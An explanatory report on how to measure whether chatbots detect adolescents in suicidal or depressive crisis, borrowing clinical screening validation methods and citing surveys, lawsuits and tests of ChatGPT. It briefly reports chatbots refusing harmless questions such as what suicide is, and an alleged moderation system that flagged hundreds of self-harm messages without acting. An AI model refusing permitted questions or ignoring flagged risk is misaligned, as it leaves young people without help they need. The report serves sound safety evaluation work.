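# Testing whether chatbots recognize adolescents in crisis: methods from clinical screening

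## Terms of screening and why chatbots are being tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI answer typed messages in ordinary language, and some of the teenagers who use them write about hurting themselves or wanting to die. Such a message contains a crisis signal, which is anything a clinician would take as a reason to ask about or act on self-harm, suicidal thoughts or severe depression. The practical questions are how often chatbots notice these signals and how to measure that. Here, "notice" means only that a chatbot's behavior changes in a way an observer can record.

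No one knows whether the chatbots teenagers use today recognize adolescents in crisis. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the published tests and found almost no research on detection in deployed consumer chatbots. Nearly all the studies relied on single messages written by researchers. Medical researchers have asked the same kind of question about questionnaires and laboratory tests for decades, and their terms apply fairly well to chatbots, though some fit awkwardly.

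### Adolescents who confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many young people talk to chatbots about their feelings range from about one in eight to more than half, probably mostly because surveys cover different age groups and word their questions differently. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice as of autumn 2025. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 that November and found that 19.2% had turned to chatbots for mental health advice, or about 8.2 million people nationally. The figure was 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Use was much more common at ages 18 to 21 than at 12 to 14, so the 19.2%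 figure overstates use among younger teenagers.

Surveys with broader questions report higher figures. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), based on a March 2026 survey, found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, as had 48% of those aged 16 and 17. That wording covers a quarrel with a friend as well as despair, and the percentages exclude children who never use AI. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found that nearly three in five had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely. Those students attend schools enrolled in the charity's own programs, so the sample is not nationally representative.

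None of these figures measures crisis signals, but two findings suggest that such signals appear in the chats. Students in the Jed survey who used AI for emotional support had more history of suicidal thoughts and behavior than other students. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, cautions in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens distress or distressed students seek out AI. And 63% of the advice-seekers whom McBain and colleagues surveyed had told nobody about it, so for some of them the chat may be the only place where a signal appears.

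Parents have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of two teenagers. A 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company and Google agreed to settle his mother's lawsuit in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A 16-year-old in California died in April 2025. His parents allege in their suit against OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, that he had discussed suicide with the chatbot for months. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

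In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI over what they call unfounded claims of safety, including claims made to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Where a product can notice distress

A chatbot product could recognize a crisis at several points. The most visible is the reply, in which the language model may ask whether the person is safe, give a helpline number or urge them to tell an adult. Many products also run a classifier, a separate program that scores each message for how likely it is to concern a topic such as self-harm. A high score can trigger a banner, a switch to a different model, a block or nothing. Staff may also read flagged conversations, or a parent may get an alert.

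One of these parts can flag a conversation for risk without the others acting on it. According to PPC Land's summary, the parents' complaint in the California case alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, and that no safeguard then ended the conversations or steered him to human help. OpenAI (2025) objects that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

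An outside test of the newest version of ChatGPT for teenagers found a similar gap. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran 450 prompts through an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource such as a helpline number. The parent's account received two alerts, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Scoring this as two hits out of 251 would be unfair, because parental alerts aren't designed to go off at every message. But ChatGPT's written replies offered a resource for roughly three in four of the prompts that warranted one, so a tester would judge the product very differently from the replies alone than from the alerts alone.

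### Target condition, index test and reference standard

Medical researchers guard against that confusion by defining three things before they count anything. The target condition is the state the test should detect. The index test is the test under evaluation. The reference standard is the best available judgment of who has the target condition, and researchers score the index test against it. In a validation study of a depression questionnaire, the target condition might be major depression, the index test a score above some cutoff, and the reference standard an interview with a psychiatrist who has not seen the score.

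The Youth AI Safety Institute's main test of ChatGPT's replies followed the same structure. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts in advance and judged that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Their judgment was the reference standard. The index test was whether ChatGPT's reply named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource. The target condition fits less neatly because it describes a message that warrants a resource, whereas in a clinic it describes a person. Testers typed the prompts, and none came from a teenager in crisis.

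Among the children in the Common Sense Media survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% recalled a chatbot telling them where to find mental health support. This figure is not a detection rate, because nobody established which of those children needed the information. Without that reference standard, the figure is hard to interpret, since it could reflect many missed crises or many ordinary conversations that called for no referral.

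### The two-by-two table

Suppose clinicians read 100 conversations between teenagers and a chatbot and find a crisis signal in 20 of them. A classifier, working separately, flags 24 of the 100. (These numbers are invented.) Sorting the conversations by the clinicians' judgment and the classifier's result gives four groups.

| | Clinicians found a signal | Clinicians found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
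| Classifier flagged | 16 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 24 |
| Classifier did not flag | 4 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Reading down the columns gives two measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 16 / 20, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test does not flag, here 72 / 80, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the false-alarm rate.

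Reading across the rows gives two predictive values. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, here 16 / 24, or 67%. This is how likely an alert is to be real when a parent receives one. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged conversations that are non-cases, here 72 / 76, or 95%. This is how likely it is that a parent who gets no alert has no crisis to miss. Both values change with how common crises are among the conversations, even when the classifier stays the same.

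An NPV of 95% shouldn't be taken at face value. Of these 100 conversations, 80 held no signal, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have an NPV of 80% and miss every crisis. Sensitivity has the opposite weakness, because a chatbot that attached a helpline number to every reply, whatever the topic, would score 100%. So a test has to report sensitivity and specificity together.

On the 201 prompts that warranted a resource, ChatGPT supplied one 77% of the time before its teenage version launched and 74% after. These percentages are sensitivities. Something like a specificity can also be calculated for 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The psychiatrists judged that none of them called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in 27 cases, so the specificity on this small set was 10%. The Youth AI Safety Institute does not count a needless referral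 as a failure, but worries that teenagers who see many of them will stop reading them.

These percentages are also less precise than they look when they are based on few cases. With only 20 true cases in the invented example, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%, so it is compatible with any true value in that range.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

The classifier in the example gives a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Someone at the company chooses the threshold, the score at which a conversation counts as flagged. The table above assumed a threshold of 0.5. Here are the same classifier's results on the same 100 conversations at three thresholds.

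| Threshold | Crises flagged (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 45% | 99% | 90% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 90% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 28 | 95% | 65% | 40% | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 finds seven more crises and adds seven false alarms. Lowering it again to 0.2 finds three more crises and adds twenty false alarms. The number of false alarms per additional crisis usually rises like this as the threshold falls, because the crises still unflagged have the scores most like those of ordinary conversations.

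The California complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%, according to PPC Land. A rule that acted only above 90% would therefore have acted on 23 messages, compared with 181 for a rule set at 50%. But all the messages came from one person, and a single one might have been enough to bring in a human. Anyone who reports a sensitivity therefore has to state whether it counts messages, conversations or people.

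The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from wartime work on radar receivers, shows every threshold as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. The three settings above are at (0.01, 0.45), (0.10, 0.80) and (0.35, 0.95). A threshold so high that it flags nothing is at the bottom left corner, and one so low that it flags everything is at the top right. A good classifier's curve rises steeply toward the top left corner, while the curve for random guessing follows the diagonal.

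The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the three points and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.91 here. This means that if one crisis conversation and one ordinary conversation are picked at random, there is a 91% chance that the crisis conversation will have the higher score, with ties counting as half.

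AUC is useful for comparing classifiers but describes a product rather poorly. It averages performance over every threshold, including ones no company would use, while a product runs at a single threshold that determines which cases it misses. Two classifiers with the same AUC can perform quite differently at thresholds where the false alarm rate is tolerable.

A chatbot's written reply has no score to adjust, so a test of replies gives a single point rather than a curve. Developers can still move that point by training or instructing the model to be more or less cautious, with the same trade-off between missed risk and false alarms. Zuromski and colleagues found both kinds of error in the published tests. Chatbots missed risk that users expressed indirectly or over several messages, and some refused to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is.

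### Screening and diagnosis

How many false alarms are acceptable depends partly on what happens after a flag. Screening separates people who need a closer look from those who, for now, do not. Diagnosis is that closer look, in which a trained person establishes what is wrong and decides what to do about it. A PPV of 67%, or even much lower, can be acceptable for a screener if the next step is a gentle question. The same PPV would be alarming if the next step were an involuntary psychiatric hold. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) notes that the prospect of such a hold may keep some people from calling a helpline.

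Chatbots are poorly suited to diagnosis. Clinicians weigh what a person says together with their circumstances and history, and earlier attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors of suicide. Most AI systems have no access to that history. Even clinicians cannot predict who will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as estimating that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A test that scored chatbots on predicting deaths would therefore require something clinicians cannot do. A screener can reasonably look instead for a current state such as suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, which range from a passive wish to be dead to an active plan.

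Suicide prevention already uses "gatekeepers", members of the public who do not diagnose but learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. One participant in the consultations wondered whether chatbots might serve as their equivalent. The comparison seems apt only if people follow up on the referral, because a screening program is worth little when nobody does. In a chat, following up usually falls to the person in distress. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. The chatbots had referred them to crisis lines, but none reported calling one.

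## How a suicide or depression screener for adolescents is validated

Young people seldom mention suicidal thoughts in a hospital unless someone asks. As of 2012, there seemed to be no brief screener for those who came to an emergency department with a physical complaint, such as an injured ankle. Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues (2012) developed one in *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*. It is now widely used, and its history shows how validation works and where it can go wrong.

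### From seventeen questions to four

The team began with 17 candidate questions drawn from research on adolescent suicide, interviews with experts, a national survey of risky behavior and an older screener. The questions covered suicidal thoughts, past attempts and risk factors such as hopelessness, bullying, drug use and isolation. Clinicians and survey specialists revised the wording, and the team tried the questions out on psychiatric inpatients and healthy youths.

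Between September 2008 and January 2011, research assistants at three urban children's hospitals asked 524 patients aged 10 to 21 all 17 questions, with the parents out of the room. Of these, 344 had come to the emergency department for medical or surgical reasons and 180 for psychiatric ones. Psychiatric patients normally account for less than 5% of visits, but the team recruited a much higher proportion to have enough at-risk young people to study.

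The reference standard was the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire (SIQ), a longer form about how often a young person has particular suicidal thoughts. Patients aged 15 and over answered 30 items, and younger patients answered 15. Patients counted as at elevated risk if they scored at least 41 on the long version or 31 on the short one, or if they endorsed several of the most serious items. By that standard, 98 of the 524 patients were at elevated risk, only 14 of whom were medical or surgical patients.

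Horowitz and colleagues then compared each candidate question with the SIQ result using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. The question about having wished to be dead in the past few weeks did best, at 0.78. Most questions about risk factors did worse. Just over half of the patients had felt hopeless at some time in their lives, so asking about this did little to distinguish the 19% at risk, and the question's kappa was 0.29. The question about bullying had a kappa of only 0.14.

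The team dropped the five questions with a kappa below 0.40 and tested combinations of the other twelve, counting a yes to any question as a positive screen. It had decided beforehand to keep the question about past suicide attempts because of their predictive value. The best combinations performed as follows. (The false-alarm counts follow from the published specificities.)

| Questions in the screener | At-risk patients missed (of 98) | False alarms (of 426) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
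|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 91% |
| 3 | 6 | 46 | 94% | 89% |
| 4 | 3 | 53 | 97% | 88% |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | 2 | 70 | 98% | 84% |

Because any yes counts as a positive screen, adding a question can identify more patients at risk but can also produce more false alarms. Adding a fourth question identified three more patients at risk and produced seven more false alarms. A fifth identified one more patient and produced another seven false alarms, and a sixth identified nobody and produced ten. The team therefore kept four questions. The final ASQ covers wishing to be dead, feeling that oneself or one's family would be better off if one were dead, thoughts of killing oneself in the past week, and any past suicide attempt. It takes less than two minutes. Staff now ask anyone who answers yes one more question, about current suicidal thoughts,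 according to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2022). The answer shows how urgent the case is but does not change the screening result.

The ASQ had a sensitivity of 96.9% (95% confidence interval 91.3 to 99.4) and a specificity of 87.6% (84.0 to 90.5). Its negative predictive value was 99.7% for medical and surgical patients and 96.9% for psychiatric patients. The 99.7% is in large part due to the low rate of risk among medical and surgical patients, 4%.

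Medical and surgical patients were also the group the team most wanted to screen, but the sensitivity for them is based on 14 cases. The ASQ identified 13 of the 14, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 66% to nearly 100%. The team also chose the questions and measured their accuracy on the same 524 patients. This tends to overstate accuracy, because a combination of questions can perform best in one sample partly by chance. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no second group of patients to check the result on.

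### Later tests of the ASQ

The result has held up in other wards. *Validation and Feasibility of the ASQ Among Pediatric Medical and Surgical Inpatients* (Horowitz, Wharff and colleagues, 2020) compared the ASQ with the SIQ in 600 hospitalized patients aged 10 to 21 and found a sensitivity of 96.7%. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* (2026) reports that another 2020 study led by Horowitz found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 89% in adult medical and surgical patients. The hospital in the 2026 paper gave the ASQ to every patient aged 12 or over and recorded 76,924 screenings in a year.

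The evidence is less consistent across ethnic groups. In the original study, the ASQ was less sensitive for Black patients than for others, but a later study found similar accuracy in Black and White youths. Nobody has validated the ASQ in American Indian and Alaska Native populations, according to *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (2026), although youths in these populations have the highest suicide rate of any group in the United States. The ASQ also misses at-risk patients who don't complete it, and its documented completion rate was about 63% in the health system where that study took place.

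These validation studies all compared the ASQ with what patients reported at about the same time. Predicting what happens to patients afterward is a harder test. DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, followed 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 from one emergency department. The ASQ had flagged 77% of those who later came back because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt, and its specificity was 85%. DeVylder also co-wrote a later study in the same department, which found a sensitivity of 67%.

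### CASSY and the prediction of attempts

The Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth (CASSY) was designed to estimate the probability that a patient will attempt suicide within three months. Its software selects each question based on the earlier answers, so a patient sees only about 11 questions from a pool of 72, always including three from the ASQ.

King, Brent and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Development and Validation of the Computerized Adaptive Screen for Suicidal Youth*, developed CASSY on 2,075 emergency patients aged 12 to 17 and tested it on another 2,754. The reference standard was whether the teenager attempted suicide in the following three months, as determined by telephone interviewers who had not seen the earlier answers. CASSY was therefore tested on predicting future behavior, whereas the ASQ, which was compared with the SIQ, was tested on detecting a present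 state.

The screener's AUC was 0.89 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, so it ranked patients almost as well in the second group. But a cutoff that gave a specificity of 80% in the first group gave 72.5% in the second, with a sensitivity of 82.4%. If King and colleagues had tested only the first group, they would have reported the 80% specificity.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (Brent, Horowitz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two screeners on 2,740 patients from the second group, 163 of whom attempted suicide within three months. The ASQ had flagged 155 of the 163, a sensitivity of 95%. It had also flagged 1,062 of the patients who did not attempt suicide, so its specificity was 59%, far below the 88% in the original study. CASSY did about equally well at a similar threshold, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64%.

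Much of that fall in specificity comes from the change of reference standard. If a teenager has suicidal thoughts every day for three months but makes no attempt, a positive screen is correct when judged against the SIQ but a false alarm when judged against later attempts, even though the teenager plainly needs help. Brent and colleagues note that most people who screen positive will have had at least one psychiatric disorder, so a referral is often justified anyway.

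Accuracy also depended heavily on why patients had come. The ASQ's specificity for later attempts was 83% among patients with physical complaints but 18% among those with psychiatric complaints, because most of the psychiatric patients answered yes to at least one question whether or not they later made an attempt. CASSY was somewhat better at telling which psychiatric patients would make an attempt, with an AUC of 0.72 against 0.57 for the ASQ, but its specificity in this group was still only 25% at the chosen threshold.

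### The PHQ-9 and the Columbia scale

The PHQ-9 (the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire) screens for depression. Each symptom is scored from 0 to 3 according to how often it has occurred, so the maximum total is 27. In 2010 Laura Richardson and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 with an independent structured diagnostic interview in 442 adolescents aged 13 to 17 who were members of a large health care system. At a cutoff of 11 or more, sensitivity for major depression was 89.5% and specificity was 77.5%, according to HealthDay's *PHQ-9 Effectively Screens Adolescents for Depression*. The usual cutoff for adults is 10, and adolescent cutoffs can differ because adolescents show distress differently.

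The PHQ-9's total score can miss suicidal thoughts, even though one of the nine items concerns thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. A teenager who has such thoughts nearly every day but few other symptoms might score as low as 3, far below the cutoff. Some people treat the PHQ-9 as a suicide screener because of that item, but Richardson's figures describe how well the total score detects depression and don't include sensitivity for suicidal ideation.

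The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is harder to summarize in two numbers because it is a structured assessment with no single cutoff. According to *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, an interviewer rates the severity of suicidal ideation on five levels, from a wish to be dead to intent with a plan. Separate parts cover the intensity of the thoughts, suicidal and self-injurious behavior, and the medical seriousness of any attempt.

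Kelly Posner and colleagues published the main validation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) in 2011. They studied 124 adolescents in treatment after a suicide attempt, 312 depressed adolescents in a medication trial, and 237 adults who had come to an emergency department for psychiatric reasons. The scale's classification of suicidal behavior agreed closely with another behavior scale and with an independent panel of evaluators. Participants whose suicidal ideation had reached either of the two highest levels, which involve intent, were more likely to attempt suicide during the studies. All the participants were already in psychiatric care or seeking it, so the results are weak evidence of how the scale would perform among ordinary teenagers. Researchers also use the C-SSRS as a reference standard. Brent and colleagues, for instance, adapted two of its questions to identify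 who had attempted suicide.

### What "validated" means

| Screener | Sample | Reference standard | Positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ | 524 emergency patients aged 10–21 | SIQ at the same visit | Any yes | 97% | 88% |
| ASQ | 2,740 emergency patients aged 12–17 | Suicide attempt within 3 months | Any yes or refusal to answer | 95% | 59% |
| CASSY | 2,754 emergency patients aged 12–17 | Suicide attempt within 3 months | Score above the cutoff from an earlier sample | 82% | 73% |
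| PHQ-9 | 442 health system members aged 13–17 | Diagnostic interview for major depression | 11 or more | 90% | 78% |

A claim that a questionnaire is "validated" makes sense only if it names the use, the population and the threshold, though people often treat validation as a permanent property of the questionnaire. The questions are the same in both rows for the ASQ, for example, but the false-alarm rate is more than three times as high in the second.

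Careful researchers validate a screener again for each new group. *Validity of the patient health questionnaire 9-item in autistic youths* (Pilunthanakul, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested the PHQ-9 separately in autistic patients aged 10 to 18, who are more prone to depression than other adolescents. A study's title can also mislead readers about who took part. *Psychometric validation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity rating scale in Spanish-speaking adolescents* (Serrani Azcurra, 2017) gives the mean age of its 1,616 participants as 24.8 years. Either that figure is a misprint or most of the participants were not adolescents, and anyone who wants to use the scale with Spanish-speaking 14-year-olds would need to find out which.

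### Reporting rules and sources of bias

Readers can check how a screener was validated only if the study reports it. Patrick Bossuyt and colleagues published a checklist for this in 2003, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD), and expanded it to 30 items in 2015. Researchers must state what the test is for, how they recruited participants, whether they fixed the cutoff in advance or chose it after seeing the data, and whether the people who scored the test knew the reference result. They must also report how many participants dropped out at each stage, the full two-by-two table, and confidence intervals. Brent and colleagues followed STARD, so readers can see that they lost contact with 30% of their patients.

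STARD-AI, which Viknesh Sounderajah and colleagues published in 2025, adds or modifies 18 items for tests that use artificial intelligence. These cover where the data came from, how the developers divided it between training and testing, how they evaluated the AI system, and whether its accuracy differs between groups of people. The checklist works quite well for a classifier that scores messages for self-harm, but less well for a chatbot's conversation, which has no single output to score.

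A study can comply fully with STARD and still be poor. To judge how far to trust the results, reviewers often use QUADAS-2, which Penny Whiting and colleagues published in 2011. Reviewers use it to check for bias in four areas, which the ASQ and CASSY studies illustrate.

Patient selection introduces bias when the people in a study differ from those who will take the test in practice. Horowitz and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning patients whom staff were able to approach. They excluded young people who came without a parent, were too ill, did not speak English or had a cognitive impairment. Twenty-two families declined because they objected to the nature of the questions. Any of these groups might answer differently from the 524 who took part.

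Bias in the index test arises when researchers adjust the test after seeing the results. One example is choosing four of 17 questions using the same data that is used to evaluate them. Another is the "optimal" CASSY cutoff, which Brent and colleagues picked because it worked best in their own sample. The 82% and 73% reported for CASSY are more trustworthy because that cutoff came from an earlier sample.

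The reference standard can be wrong, or can depend on the test. This is probably the most serious weakness of the ASQ study. Patients answered the SIQ right after the candidate questions, in the same interview. A teenager who hid suicidal thoughts on one set of questions probably hid them on the other, and would then count as a true negative. The 97% is therefore best read as the share of young people willing to disclose suicidal thoughts on a long questionnaire who also disclosed them on a short one.

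Flow and timing concerns who gets the reference standard, and when. The ASQ study did well on this because nearly everyone who enrolled completed both questionnaires in one visit. In the comparison with CASSY, the patients who dropped out before the three-month interview were poorer, more often Black and more often in the hospital for psychiatric reasons, and nobody knows how many of them attempted suicide. *Suicide Prevention in Youth* (2025) points out that some earlier studies followed up only the patients who had screened positive. This extreme form of verification bias leaves missed cases uncounted, so sensitivity cannot be calculated from these studies.

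### Accuracy and benefit

Even a very accurate screener is useful only if treatment helps the people it identifies and this help outweighs the harm of false alarms. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that grades preventive care, judges screening by this standard. Most American insurers must cover services that the panel grades A or B at no cost to the patient.

USPSTF's *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) gives screening for major depression at ages 12 to 18 a B grade, which here means moderate certainty of a moderate net benefit. It gives an I grade, for insufficient evidence, to depression screening at 11 or younger and to suicide-risk screening at any age up to 18. An I means that the USPSTF could not tell whether benefits exceed harms, not that it recommends against screening.

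The panel found no study, for either condition, that compared the health of screened and unscreened young people. For depression, it could argue indirectly that if screeners find depressed teenagers and treatment helps them, screening probably helps. Seven studies with 3,316 participants measured the accuracy of depression screeners. Sensitivity ranged from 59% to 94% and specificity from 38% to 97%, but the panel judged the evidence adequate for adolescents. (It identified no study of the PHQ-9, presumably because Richardson's did not meet its criteria.) Thirteen randomized trials with 2,156 participants tested treatments, and both psychotherapy and medication improved symptoms.

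For suicide risk, the evidence was weak on both screening accuracy and treatment. The panel accepted only one accuracy study in adolescents. Among its 580 participants, the screener had a sensitivity of 87% to 91%, depending on the reference standard, and a specificity of 60%. The panel excluded other suicide screeners because it could not establish their accuracy by its own methods. Sixteen trials with 3,034 participants tested treatments for suicide risk. Scores on a hopelessness scale improved, but the results for self-harm, hospital visits and deaths were mixed or not statistically significant, and the trials were too small to be conclusive.

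Evidence about harm was also limited. In two trials with 2,675 participants, asking about suicide caused no more short-term distress than not asking. No study measured stigma, labeling or unnecessary medication.

Other bodies have reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. The USPSTF notes that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends screening everyone aged 12 and over for suicide risk, in a blueprint it released with a suicide-prevention foundation and federal mental health experts. The disagreement is more about whether to wait for trials, when the condition can be fatal and asking seems to do little harm, than about how well the screeners work.

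The US health department named eight new members to the Task Force in September 2026 (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). In November the panel held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025. The topics listed in AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) did not include adolescent depression or suicide risk, and the 2022 positions still stand.

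### What carries over to chatbots

Much of this method applies to chatbots with little change, because those parts don't require the test to be a questionnaire. A tester can define the target condition in advance, have clinicians judge the conversations without seeing how the chatbot responded, and choose any threshold using one set of conversations before measuring accuracy on another. The tester can then report results separately for different groups of teenagers.

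These validation methods are hard to apply to chatbots mainly because they rely on the questionnaire staying the same. The four ASQ questions have kept their meaning since 2012, so a study from 2020 is still relevant to their use today. Even CASSY, which varies its questions, draws them from a fixed pool. A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, and its reply also depends on the earlier conversation. Testers therefore need to run each case several times and record the product version, account settings and date. After the developer updates the model, the old sensitivity figure describes a version that teenagers can no longer use, and only retesting can show how much the accuracy has changed.

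Everyone who takes a questionnaire also gets the same questions, whereas a chatbot often responds only to what a teenager chooses to write. Four "no" answers on the ASQ are a negative result, and a refusal to answer counts as a positive one. If a teenager asks a chatbot only about homework, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence about that teenager's state of mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the at-risk teenagers who use a chatbot ever write a crisis signal, and that the chatbot detects 90% of those who do. A test on conversations would show a sensitivity of 90%, but the chatbot would have detected only 45% of the teenagers at risk.

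The Task Force's positions concern young people with no recognized signs of depression or suicide risk. A teenager who has told a chatbot about wanting to die is outside that group, so the I grade is no reason for the chatbot to ignore the message. But a chatbot that asked every teenage user about suicide would be screening in the Task Force's sense, and the lack of evidence that such screening helps would matter.

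A developer could have its chatbot put the ASQ questions to users word for word. Patients completed CASSY on a tablet, so asking by computer is feasible. But the published accuracy figures come from hospitals, where teenagers knew that staff were nearby and might act on their answers. Teenagers might be more or less candid with a chatbot, and only a new validation study could show which. In Horowitz's study, every patient who screened positive also had a psychiatric assessment. *The Cost of Universal Suicide Risk Screening for Adolescents in Emergency Departments* puts the average cost of universal CASSY screening at $5.77 per adolescent. Most of that pays for the staff who evaluate those who screen positive, so a chatbot company that copied only the questions would avoid most of the cost but leave out the evaluation.

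## What counts as a crisis signal, and what counts as detecting it

Testers often report how well a chatbot handles "suicide and self-harm" or "mental health crises". These labels cover several states that call for different kinds of help, and a chatbot may detect one far more often than another. Testers also have to decide whether to count messages or people as cases, and whether detection means a rise in a classifier's score, a good reply or an alert to a parent. Testers who decide differently can report very different sensitivities for the same chatbot.

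### Six states under one label

| State | Meaning | What a teenager might write (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | Weeks of low mood or lost interest, with other symptoms such as poor sleep | "nothing's fun anymore, i just lie there" |
| Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) | Deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die | "i hurt myself again but i'm not trying to die" |
| Passive ideation | Wishing to be dead, without thoughts of acting | "i wish i just wouldn't wake up" |
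| Active ideation | Thoughts of killing oneself | "i keep thinking about killing myself" |
| Plan | Having worked out how, when or where | "i've figured out when i'd do it" |
| Intent | Meaning to act | "i'm going to do it this weekend" |

The last four rows are roughly in order of severity, but people move in both directions, sometimes within one conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out. A teenager may also have a detailed plan without intending to use it, or intend to act without having a plan. Depression and NSSI don't fit neatly into this order. Many depressed teenagers never think of suicide, and NSSI by definition involves no wish to die, although it often occurs alongside suicidal thoughts and raises the risk of a later attempt. A conversation may therefore need more than one label.

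NSSI and suicidal thoughts also call for different replies. For NSSI, a therapist might teach other ways of coping with strong emotions. For suicidal thoughts, the therapist might work with the patient to write a safety plan that lists warning signs, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer.

A single score for all six states depends on how many messages from each the tester included. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of messages that state a plan or intent but only 40% of those that express passive ideation. On a test with 80 messages of the first kind and 20 of the second, its sensitivity is 84%. With the proportions reversed, it is 51%. Neither figure shows that the classifier misses most messages expressing passive ideation.

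Clinical screening tools also differ in what they count as a crisis signal. The item on suicidal thoughts in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire also counts thoughts of hurting oneself and covers only the past two weeks, according to *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth*. The ASQ suicide screener has no question about nonsuicidal self-injury but counts suicide attempts at any time in life. Wolf, Fatima and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of the ASQ suicide risk screening in routine pediatric diabetes care*, gave both to 309 diabetes patients aged 11 to 24. The PHQ-9 item flagged 5.9% of those with type 1 diabetes and 12.5% of those with type 2, while the ASQ flagged 8.4% and 19.4%.

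They then used the ASQ as the reference standard for the PHQ-9. A patient who thought about self-injury but had no wish to die could therefore answer both questionnaires truthfully and count as a false positive. Differences between measures can be much larger in other groups. *Elevated rate of suicide risk in individuals with opioid use disorder* reports that three measures of suicide risk, given on the same day, flagged 4.1%, 12.4% and 30.6% of participants. The highest figure came from the ASQ, perhaps partly because it counts attempts from years ago.

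### Present states and future attempts

The ASQ counts old attempts, so it mixes the past with the present. If a teenager tells a chatbot about an attempt two years ago, that is a crisis signal, because a clinician would ask about it. But it does not establish that the teenager has suicidal thoughts today, so a test should label past and present separately. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues), a clinician-labeled test set covering seven kinds of crisis, includes labels for time.

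Predicting a future attempt is a different task that requires researchers to follow people over time. Even a large study may include too few deaths to estimate the risk of suicide precisely. Of the 15,003 young emergency patients in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, three died by suicide, two of whom had screened positive on the ASQ. The estimated risk of death was 4.5 times as high after a positive screen, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 49.6, so the data are compatible with either a lower risk or a much higher one.

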